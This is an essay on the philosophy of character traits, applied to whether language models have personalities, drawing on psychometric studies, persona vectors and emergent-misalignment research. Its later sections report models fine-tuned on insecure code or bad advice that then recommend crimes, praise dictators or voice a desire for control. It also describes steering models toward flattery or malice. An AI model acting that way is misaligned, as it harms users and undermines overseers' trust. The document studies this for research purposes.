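Gerald has treated people kindly for fifty years and privately despises them. If he acts kindly for his reputation, he would stop once he was sure nobody could find out. His tendencies therefore differ from a kind man's, even if he never gets the chance to show it. Schwitzgebel makes the similar point that an extravert who is acting like an introvert for a large sum of money is still an extravert.

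Suppose instead that Gerald still despises the people he helps, but would go on being kind even if nobody could find out, because he thinks he ought to. We might call him dutiful, but hardly warm. If he also lost the contempt, and had the thoughts and feelings of a kind man in any circumstances we can think of, we could no longer say he was pretending. We can judge all three versions of the case without knowing anything about Gerald's brain, but only if we count his inner life as part of his character.

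### A soldier who never saw combat

When Nora went back for her colleague, it seemed that she had already been brave before the fire. The British philosopher Michael Dummett asked whether a man named Jones, who dies without ever facing danger, was brave. According to *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, a behaviourist who reduces character to conduct has to say that it was neither true nor false that Jones was brave, whereas many of us think there must be some fact of the matter. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett’s ‘Truth’* (2017) mentions that such a fact might lie in the structure of Jones's brain or in what is true of him in other possible worlds, roughly what he would have done if things had gone differently.

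These two answers fit together. If Jones had an exact duplicate, with the same brain and the same past, it is hard to believe that Jones would have stood his ground and the duplicate would have run away, unless chance played a part. What an untested person would do seems to depend on what he is already like inside. I think this is the best argument that the basis of a disposition matters, and it agrees with the claim by Prior and colleagues that every disposition must have one.

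The basis matters, though, because it makes it true that Jones was brave, not because it gives us a rival test of bravery. If we could use a scan to predict how he would behave under fire, we would treat the result as a sign of bravery because of that prediction. Schwitzgebel does not even require a basis, and is willing to imagine aliens who have all the right tendencies but are solid balsa wood inside.

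### Two honest shopkeepers

Two shopkeepers always give the right change, one because he thinks cheating is wrong and the other because a reputation for cheating would ruin him. If a customer who will never return overpays, only the first calls her back. Different reasons usually lead to different conduct in some circumstances. So someone who judges character by dispositions to behave can take reasons into account, provided they consider circumstances that may never arise.

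Which circumstances should count is less clear. The two men are equally honest if we count only ordinary days in the shop, but not if we include the customer on her way to the airport. How strict the dispositional criterion is therefore depends on the range of circumstances we apply it to. In the extreme case, the two men would behave alike in every circumstance, and their thoughts and feelings would match as well. They would then seem to have the same reasons, and could differ only in the mechanisms in their heads.

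### When families ask for a scan

Martin, a patient man of 62, starts insulting waiters and shoplifting. His wife takes him to a doctor rather than concluding that she has misjudged him for forty years. A scan shows a tumour pressing on the front of his brain, and she blames the tumour, not him. Premise 1 of the argument from practice is false in this case, because people do look inside the head, and what they find changes their judgement.

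A dispositional account can explain much of this. Martin's patience is a tendency that holds when other things are equal, and a tumour, like steroids, can mean that they are not. Besides, his wife wanted a scan only because his conduct had changed. If the scan had shown a harmless cyst that affected nothing he did or felt, she would have had no reason to think differently of his character.

Suppose instead that Martin had had a growth in his brain since childhood, that his patience depended on it, and that he became permanently irritable when surgeons removed it. Most people would say that the operation had changed him, not that he had never really been patient. Abnormal tissue disrupts the pattern of his life in the first story but sustains it in the second.

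Dementia is a harder case because the person does not recover. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, can make a considerate woman callous for the rest of her life. One of her sons may say that her character has changed, and the other that she is no longer herself. If a trait is a lasting tendency, the first son is right. The second may only mean that nobody should blame her, and a scan showing the damage can matter for blame even if it does not matter for character.

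But he may mean that his mother's real character is the one she had when her brain was healthy. He would then be treating one state of her brain as her own and another as an intrusion, and he cannot tell which is which from her conduct alone. Similarly, to apply Schwitzgebel's phrase "other things being equal", someone has to decide that a tumour counts as interference and that ordinary ageing of the brain does not. Inner structure can therefore affect which conduct counts as evidence of character, even if character does not consist in inner structure.

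### Why practice has not had to choose

In most of these cases, people's judgements follow tendencies to act, think and feel, and become uncertain mainly where illness is involved. This is reasonable support for the dispositional criterion among human beings, provided that the criterion covers thoughts and feelings. It is not conclusive, because human beings with similar tendencies usually have a similar basis for them. Someone who acts kindly for decades, for example, usually has feelings like those of other kind people and a brain that works in broadly the same way. We therefore cannot tell from these judgements alone whether people would follow the tendencies or the basis if someone had one without the other.

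We recognise character by behaviour, much as people before the rise of chemistry recognised water by its look and taste. As long as nearly everything that looked and tasted like water was H₂O, you could not tell from this whether they used "water" to mean the appearance or the substance. Similarly, doctors had to choose whether "polio" meant the symptoms or the disease caused by the virus only when they found patients with the symptoms and no virus.

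Putnam eventually concluded that any organism in the same state as a human being in pain, in all relevant respects, is in pain. Nobody is likely to dispute this, but it leaves open which respects are relevant. Everyday practice shows that, for character, tendencies are relevant and past acts matter mainly as evidence of them, but it gives little guidance on whether the underlying mechanisms are relevant too.

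Schwitzgebel's visitors from a distant star do not fill this gap, because he stipulates that they have conscious experiences. Nobody can stipulate this about a real being that behaves like us but is built very differently, such as a language model. People could call it "kind" because of how it behaves, as they call a newly discovered substance poisonous if it kills. They could also wait to learn what is inside it, as the doctors did with polio. Neither choice would break a rule that speakers already follow.

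## Do personality tests measure traits in language models?

Many researchers test whether a language model has a character by giving it questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Such a model has first learned to predict words and has then usually been trained to follow instructions and answer questions. The researcher enters an item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and records the number that the model produces or assigns the highest probability.

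Bob can answer an item about shyness by remembering how he behaved at his last three receptions. A language model has no such experiences to remember, so it is unclear what its answers could describe.

### The favourable case

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models with two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items. A single set of answers from a model would contain no correlations to analyse, so the researchers varied the prompts. They put a short biography before each item, for example of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli, and varied the wording of the instructions and the rating scale. This produced 1,250 versions of the test for each model, which they analysed much as a psychologist would analyse answers from 1,250 people.

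They then applied the usual standards for a psychological test. Answers to items about the same trait had to correlate with one another. Extraversion scores on the long questionnaire had to correlate with extraversion scores on the short one, and much more strongly than with scores for the other traits. The scores also had to correlate with 11 related tests at least as strongly as they do in people. Some models met these standards, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those further trained to follow instructions. When the researchers used trait adjectives to tell a model what personality to adopt, its questionnaire scores changed as intended, and so did the social media posts it wrote.

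The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the finding to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Even for those models, the 1,250 "respondents" were one program playing slightly different people. The results show that the program can play a character consistently, which is a real ability. But a good novelist could also fill in the forms for 1,250 characters, and the answers might pass every test without revealing the novelist's own personality.

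### Forward and reversed items

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models the 300-item questionnaire without the biographies. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked each item in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

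Their test relies on questionnaires including both forward and reversed items for a trait. Agreeing with a forward item for neuroticism, such as "I worry about things", indicates high neuroticism, while agreeing with a reversed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates low neuroticism. An anxious person will tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, but someone who favours high numbers whatever the item will agree with both. Psychologists call a tendency like favouring high numbers a response bias.

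Meyer and colleagues' equation for the answer that respondent *i* gives to item *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait level is θ, the response bias is *b*, and ε is noise. The sign *k* is 1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and *R* the average answer to the reversed items, the estimates are

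- trait: *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2
- bias: (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4 on both the forward and the reversed neuroticism items. Its trait level is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, which is neutral, and its bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1, because it has agreed both that it worries and that it stays calm. An anxious person who averaged 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones would have a trait level of 4 and no bias.

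The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reversed averages, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Across the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues found:

| | Correlation between forward and reversed averages | Share of differences due to response bias |
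|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −.69 to −.82 | 9–16% |
| 56 models | +.61 to +.81 | 81–90% |

In this statistical model, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people, which gives 9 percent, and +.68 in language models, which gives 84 percent. Five of the language models answered every item with the same number, but leaving them out only lowered the language models' correlations to between +.55 and +.74.

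These shares describe differences among models. If all 56 models were equally calm, calmness would add nothing to the differences, and the method would attribute any remaining differences to bias. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the neutral midpoint, so most of them did not share a strong personality on this questionnaire either.

Nobody knows what produces the bias. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. A tendency to agree with the user, which developers often create by accident, wouldn't explain the low answers, because it would push every model's answers upwards.

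### When a habit looks like a trait

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking, including gambling tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk. A researcher can check for this by "reversing" the problem, which means swapping the labels on the safe and risky options.

Across all 29 measures, the more evenly a measure balanced its forward and reversed items, the less consistent the models' answers were. The correlation between balance and consistency was −.95, compared with −.41 in people. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and reliability ranged from .85 to .96. Psychologists would normally take these figures as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero. The pattern persisted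 when the researchers changed how they presented the items and extracted the answers.

The answers to a one-sided measure therefore have a common cause. A latent-variable realist who saw only the forward-keyed items would be right that something unobserved produced the answers, but wrong about what it was.

The bias also lets a researcher change the result by choosing which items to use. For the model with averages of 4 on both kinds of item, the forward items alone give a neuroticism score of 4, which makes the model look anxious. The reversed items alone, after the usual rescoring, give a score of 2, which makes it look calm. Meyer and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine published profiles, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. The criticism applies less to trait scores from the 300-item questionnaire than to scores from one-sided scales, because the questionnaire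 has nearly equal numbers of forward and reversed items, so a constant bias mostly cancels out.

The figures of 81 to 90 percent come mainly from freely available models, which made up 46 of the 56 and had at most 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. The other ten were proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including the ones most people use. These were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Their forward and reversed averages still correlated positively, but ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about this group.

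### Do the answers predict conduct?

Even a questionnaire free of response bias might not predict what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-following models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some cards carried a penalty. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer.

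About 24 percent of the links between a trait score and behaviour in a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent matched the direction found in earlier research on people, when chance would give 50 percent. Only the largest Qwen model did reliably better than chance, at 82 percent. Instructing the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave way to the user.

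The tasks may partly explain why the models' trait scores predicted their behavior poorly. Trait scores predict single acts poorly in people too, and an agreeable woman won't necessarily change her mind about a moral dilemma because someone disagrees. Two later studies addressed this objection with scenarios closer to the questionnaire items.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, started from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each statement as general advice, such as that people who are upset with someone should try to see that person's side, and turned it into realistic requests for advice with two possible answers. Ten people chose the better answer in each of the 2,262 resulting scenarios. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to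 Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten preferred waiting, while Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking.

The researchers compared 25 models' advice with the models' own ratings of the statements. They used only scenarios that divided people, since in a clear-cut case even a cautious adviser might recommend acting at once. All the models rated the statements about impulsiveness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. But about half of people also choose the impulsive option in such scenarios, so the better evidence of a mismatch is that a model's ratings often didn't predict whether its advice would be more or less impulsive than other models' advice.

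Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested the scenarios in *ActTraitBench* on people and kept the 11 in which decisions correlated with the matching part of a Big Five questionnaire, at between .21 and .54. Respondents entered a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points they would allocate, and then explained the choice in about 50 words. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 to 5 for the trait, and its scores agreed closely with human raters' scores on a sample.

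The researchers measured the gap between questionnaire and decisions by squaring the difference for each of the Big Five and averaging the squares. The gap for people was 0.445, a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point. It was larger in 11 of the 14 models:

| | Neuroticism in questionnaire | Neuroticism in decisions | Gap across all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.82 | 2.89 | 0.445 |
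| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.22 | 2.93 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5 | 1.08 | 3.39 | 1.789 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.89 | 3.56 | 1.834 |

Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower for neuroticism on the questionnaire than in their decisions. The exception, a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, also had the smallest overall gap (0.189), but only because most of its scores on both measures were near the midpoint. The general pattern may arise because developers train models to describe themselves as calm and pleasant, and this training has less effect on other kinds of answer.

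These comparisons assume that a decision indicates the same trait in a model as in a person. If Alice would pay extra to hear a medical result a day early, she may well be anxious. A model that offers a high amount in the same scenario has no result to wait for, and may only be producing what people tend to write.

Yang and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt personalities with a target score of 4 or 2 on a trait. In 12 of the 14 models, the questionnaire scores came closer to the targets than the decisions did, though in two of these the difference was negligible. The instructions still affected the decisions. If they had no effect, a model's decisions would score the same for both targets and miss them by at least one point on average. The models' decisions missed by 0.32 to 0.92 points. Personality instructions can therefore influence what a model does as well as how it describes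 itself, although Han and colleagues found almost no effect in their tasks.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in 11 models with assigned personalities. The models' Big Five answers were as consistent with one another as people's are, with average reliabilities of .79 to .86, but correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07. Models that had rated themselves as unwilling to defer to the user did tend to stand firm, but this depended on their being able to see those ratings when they chose. People may also find it harder to give in just after writing that they never do.

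### What a failed questionnaire leaves open

The questionnaires may not suit language models. "I like to go to parties" is a sensible item for Alice, but a program without a body cannot go to a party. Meyer and colleagues suggest that stable profiles might appear in tests designed for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found the same gap between self-reports and behavior with a questionnaire built for them, so more suitable items may not be enough, and the problem may be asking a model to describe itself at all.

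Other methods avoid self-description. Meyer and colleagues mention one in which models judge more than 100,000 words. Researchers then remove the preferences that all the models share and each model's bias towards one end of the scale, and look for individual differences in what remains.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also found evidence of stable tendencies. They put each scenario to each model 20 times. Even where people were evenly divided, on average more than 91 percent of a model's answers recommended the same action. This is consistency within a single situation, like that of Mischel and Shoda's campers who reacted the same way each time an adult warned them. But when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83 percent of those answers also agreed. Most models therefore share many of these tendencies, and comparing one model with another would miss them.

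Bob might circle 4 for every item on a questionnaire because he wants to finish quickly and go to lunch. A psychologist would learn nothing about his shyness from his answers, but she could still learn about it by watching him at a reception.

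## Which idea of a trait do descriptions of an AI model's character rely on?

Researchers can watch a language model much as the psychologist could watch Bob at a reception. They can also put it in the same situation a thousand times, read its internal activity while it answers, and change that activity. What they mean by the model's "character" tends to depend on which of these methods they use.

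The companies that develop the models mostly write about conduct. Meyer and colleagues note that developers publish detailed specifications of the values and personality they intend a model to have. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, Claude's Constitution, explicitly describes a character and guides the later stages of training. Anthropic calls the wider practice "character training", which aims at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness (*Narrative Landscape*, 2026).

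A document that sets out a model's intended character is like the page in a hotel's staff manual that says receptionists are friendly. Someone still has to check whether a particular receptionist is. *Narrative Landscape* argues that researchers should identify models' dispositions as "empirically observable regularities", which is close to Buss and Craik's programme for people. *EigenBench* (2025) did something similar with five models. It gave each model five different instructions, one neutral and four asking for an outlook such as empathetic or utilitarian, and scored the 25 combinations. The instruction accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the model for 21 percent. *EigenBench* takes the 21 percent as evidence that models have dispositions of their own. As in the experiments on bystanders and obedience, the split depends on how sharply the instructions differed,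 so another set of instructions could give different figures.

### Turning a trait up and down

Other researchers look for the trait inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it.

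Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. They average (5, 2) when the model flatters the user and (2, −2) when it avoids flattery. The difference, (3, 4), is the flattery direction. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (.6, .8). To see how far a new answer lies along it, multiply the matching numbers and add:

- typical flattering answer: 5 × .6 + 2 × .8 = 4.6
- typical plain answer: 2 × .6 − 2 × .8 = −0.4
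- new answer with activations (4, 1): 4 × .6 + 1 × .8 = 3.2

The new answer is nearer the flattering end. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. Adding (.6, .8) once would raise the new answer's reading from 3.2 to 4.2. If the direction affects flattery, adding it should make the model flatter more, and subtracting it should make the model flatter less.

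Chen and colleagues found directions for malice, flattery and making things up, and later for four more traits including humour, in two small models. Beckmann and Butlin report that steering along these directions changed the models' behaviour. But the directions moved together when the models were trained further, so the seven were not independent.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from a change in conduct and looked for what had changed inside. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training (called fine-tuning) on wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find the source, the researchers used a program that breaks activations down into 2.1 million features, and then:

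1. picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training
2. raised each of these in the original model to see whether it began to give malicious answers
3. lowered the most effective ones in the badly trained models to see whether the malicious answers stopped
4. read the texts that activated each remaining feature most strongly.

Ten features passed the two-way test. The strongest responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same test on other models, including Gemma 2 9B.

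This is the kind of evidence Boag wanted for human traits, because researchers can measure and change the activations without counting any acts. Changing them resembles the suggestion to test Eysenck's theory of extraversion by giving people a stimulant. But steering shows only what conduct the direction can produce. A drug that makes everyone hungry does not show that hearty eaters have more of it in their blood. Lowering the feature in the badly trained models is better evidence, since it removes conduct that was already there.

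Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas raising a sarcasm feature did. These results do not point to a single trait of malice either. The narrower features had separate effects, as the narrower parts of conscientiousness and neuroticism do in people.

### Character as a latent variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, use the realist's term "latent variable" for character. They collected ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 answer them as a character that was evil, flattering, or prone to confidently making things up. They fine-tuned two smaller models on these answers, using 6,000 for each combination of character and subject. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers that were merely wrong.

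The models trained on evil answers became much more malicious on unrelated questions and kept their scores on a test of general knowledge. Those trained on wrong answers scored somewhat lower on that test and showed almost no malice, although the same kind of training had a clear effect on GPT-4o. All three characters carried over to subjects outside the training, evil more weakly than the other two. Su and colleagues conclude that training had changed the model's character, which they describe as a "latent control variable" that governs how a model responds across tasks.

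The behavioural result is clear enough, but it is weak evidence for a variable of this kind. Every evil answer in the training data displayed the trait, so the models may have learned a way of answering that suits any subject. The paper's explanation is also circular, like the one about Ruth's dominance, because it defines character as a set of tendencies that are stable across contexts and then uses character to explain why they are stable.

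Evidence from inside the models could avoid this circularity. Su and colleagues found that the further training examples pushed a model's activations along the evil persona vector, the more evil its conduct was afterwards. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not remove the vector to test whether the evil conduct would also disappear.

### One bad habit, many bad habits

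Su and colleagues set out to explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions unrelated to code were malicious, and about 6 percent were on a broader set of 48 questions. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the content of the code cannot be the whole cause. A third team has reported that the effect mostly does not appear in openly available models, so it may depend a good deal on the model and the method of training.

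Coaching people to be more outgoing made them more sociable but barely changed their assertiveness. Training a model in a single habit, however, changed many kinds of behavior, as one would expect if the training strengthened a common cause. The change was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned GPT-4o's malicious answers by training it on 120 examples of secure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well.

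A network of behaviours that strengthen one another could also turn one change into many. A model has nothing quite like Bob's friends and invitations, since its answer in one conversation does not normally affect the next. But the same parameters help produce many kinds of conduct, so training that changes one kind may change related kinds, and through them others, even if the model has no single variable for character.

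Two recent papers suggest how to separate these explanations. Neither discusses network models of personality, so applying their results to that dispute is an inference.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the common cause before any bad training had taken place. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected who the model took to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects and found that the resulting directions overlapped heavily. This small shared set of directions is the "persona subspace". Nadaf then intervened on it in two ways:

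| Intervention | Malicious answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data, nothing removed | 27.7% | |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at increasing strength | 0% to 45.4% | no malicious answers |

This goes beyond correlation, but it is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks, because the model with the subspace removed did not learn the narrow bad habit either. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from .90 to zero, so the result cannot show whether that habit would have spread to other conduct. Removing the subspace may have stopped misconduct from spreading, or it may have removed the model's ability to act as a bad adviser at all. Nadaf acknowledges this, and also that all the results come from one model.

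Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a third explanation, that bad training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four families of models answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before that training and 48 percent after training on secure code. The models also answered the same question in the same role less consistently.

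Inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, the differences between characters took up fewer dimensions after the bad training. The change was small in most layers and clearer in the last ones, where the number of effective dimensions fell by about 10 percent. This is rather weak evidence, because training on secure code had also badly damaged the model's coherence.

A good experiment would fine-tune a model on insecure code and make sure that it goes on writing insecure code. One version would block the persona subspace during training. The other, which Costa and Vicente suggest, would add a second training goal that keeps the model's answers in other roles as they were. The three explanations predict different results for the broad misconduct:

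| Explanation | Subspace blocked | Answers in other roles held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | disappears | remains |
| Direct links between kinds of conduct | mostly remains | remains |
| Collapse of distinct characters | mostly remains | shrinks |

The first column has a weakness, because blocking the subspace would also cut any links between kinds of conduct that run through it, making a network look like a common cause. In that case, researchers would need to compare models that started from different bad habits. A single cause should change the other kinds of conduct in the same proportions whichever habit came first, whereas a network should most change the kinds nearest to that habit. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.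 This difference counts against one cause with fixed effects, but several causes, such as Wang and colleagues' ten features, would explain it as well as a network does.

### The bearer of the character

We can judge people's character by their conduct partly because human beings are built alike. Models are built differently, so their conduct is a less reliable guide to their character. For example, we wouldn't expect a programmer who writes careless code to praise dictators, but some models trained to write insecure code have done so. Some human patterns still carry over, because models learn from human writing. One account of emergent misalignment is that a model trained on bad answers continues the text as the kind of person who would give them.

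Researchers also routinely look inside models, but it is harder to say which state of a model is its own than it was with Martin, who had been patient for years before his tumour. Developers produce the helpful assistant that users meet by deliberately altering a model, and a little more alteration can produce a malicious version. In a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, a direction that separates the assistant from other characters also had an effect in models that had not yet received assistant training. This suggests that the training doesn't create the assistant entirely from scratch, but that doesn't make the assistant the model's true self.

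The hardest problem is that one model can play many characters. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from teacher to ghost. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation in activations between roles. The assistant character was at one end of the main dimension. When a user kept asking about the model's own experience, its activations drifted away from that end, and it began to claim that it was conscious. Keeping the activations near the assistant's end prevented this.

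"The model is patient" could therefore be about the program as a whole, one conversation, or one of the characters. Beckmann and Butlin describe several answers:

- David Chalmers argues that the model behaves too variously across contexts to have a coherent character. He favours the thread, the sequence of processing that carries a conversation forward even if the company switches models partway through.
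- Jonathan Birch thinks too little connects one step of the computation with the next for anything to persist, and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion.
- Beckmann and Butlin themselves think a persona, which they define as a stable and recognisable profile of dispositions, is a serious candidate, along with the processing of a single conversation by one model.

They compare a change of persona with what happened to Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull. Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people think the same man survived with a different character. One could say the same of a conversation in which the assistant's persona changes. Who survives may not matter much for ascribing traits, provided the speaker specifies which period of behavior the trait word covers.

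Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment that suggests how a persona lasts through a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and altered only the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the altered model always called itself a language model. The model's earlier conduct helped sustain its present conduct, as in a network, though the influence ran along a single direction. They present the result as preliminary.

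### Can a model have dispositions of its own?

Some philosophers think the right dispositions are enough, at least for having beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates a narrow version of dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious feelings, from a wide version, which includes tendencies to have them. It concludes that nearly all the theories it considers suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Someone who accepts the narrow version or their view could, it seems, easily go on to call a model patient. Schwitzgebel's account of traits is closer to the wide version, so a model with no feelings would match only part of the profile of a patient person, and he would presumably call it "kind of" patient.

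Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, rejects the ascription for current models. Zare accepts that they contain representations of emotions that affect what they do, but argues that character needs three further things:

1. Something must be at stake for the system itself. A sentence saying that the battery is low can be ignored or contradicted by the next sentence, while a flat battery cannot.
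2. Its past must change it. People become courageous by facing fear repeatedly, whereas a stored transcript only gives a model more text to read.
3. It must have a lasting model of itself that ties its values to its history.

Zare also cites the work on persona vectors as a sign that a model's persona is a "controllable parameter" and not a commitment that the model maintains for itself.

Paroxetine lowered patients' neuroticism, so that last argument would also imply that their neuroticism had never been theirs, which nobody concludes. The three conditions are more plausible for courage or loyalty than for the traits developers usually advertise. It is hard to see why a model would need a battery to be concise, or an autobiography to be curious about a user's question. Zare explicitly discusses character in Aristotle's sense, in which a virtuous person feels the right things as well as doing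 them. Someone who calls a model "kind" in that sense is claiming more than its conduct can show.

### When a later model has "the same character"

Suppose a company replaces its assistant with a later model and announces that the assistant has kept its patient, curious character. If a trait word summarizes past conduct, the company is comparing the two models' records, and on the day of release the new model's record consists mostly of tests.

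If the word names a disposition, the two models must respond alike across some range of situations. Testers can put both models into situations that neither has met, which nobody could do for Dummett's soldier. They still have to choose the range, as with the two shopkeepers. Two models may be equally patient for ten minutes and differ after three hours with an abusive user.

If the trait is an inner variable, similar answers do not show that the old and new models share it. Activations have meaning only within the model that produced them, so researchers cannot look for the old model's patience vector in the new one. They would have to find a new direction and check that it has the same effect. The study of 275 roles shows that such comparisons are possible. The main dimension ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above .92. The second dimension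 contrasted groups with individuals in two of the models, but informal characters with systematic ones in the third. Two models might therefore share one trait in this sense and not another.

On the network view, two models have the same character if their kinds of conduct are connected in the same way. A difference in those connections may show only when something disturbs the models. In Costa and Vicente's study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had almost identical scores for good conduct before any bad training, 93.3 and 93.2 out of 100. After both were trained on the same insecure code, GPT-4.1 scored 41.9 and GPT-4o scored 67.7. That difference matters to a company that lets its customers fine-tune the model, though not to someone who only wants a patient assistant.
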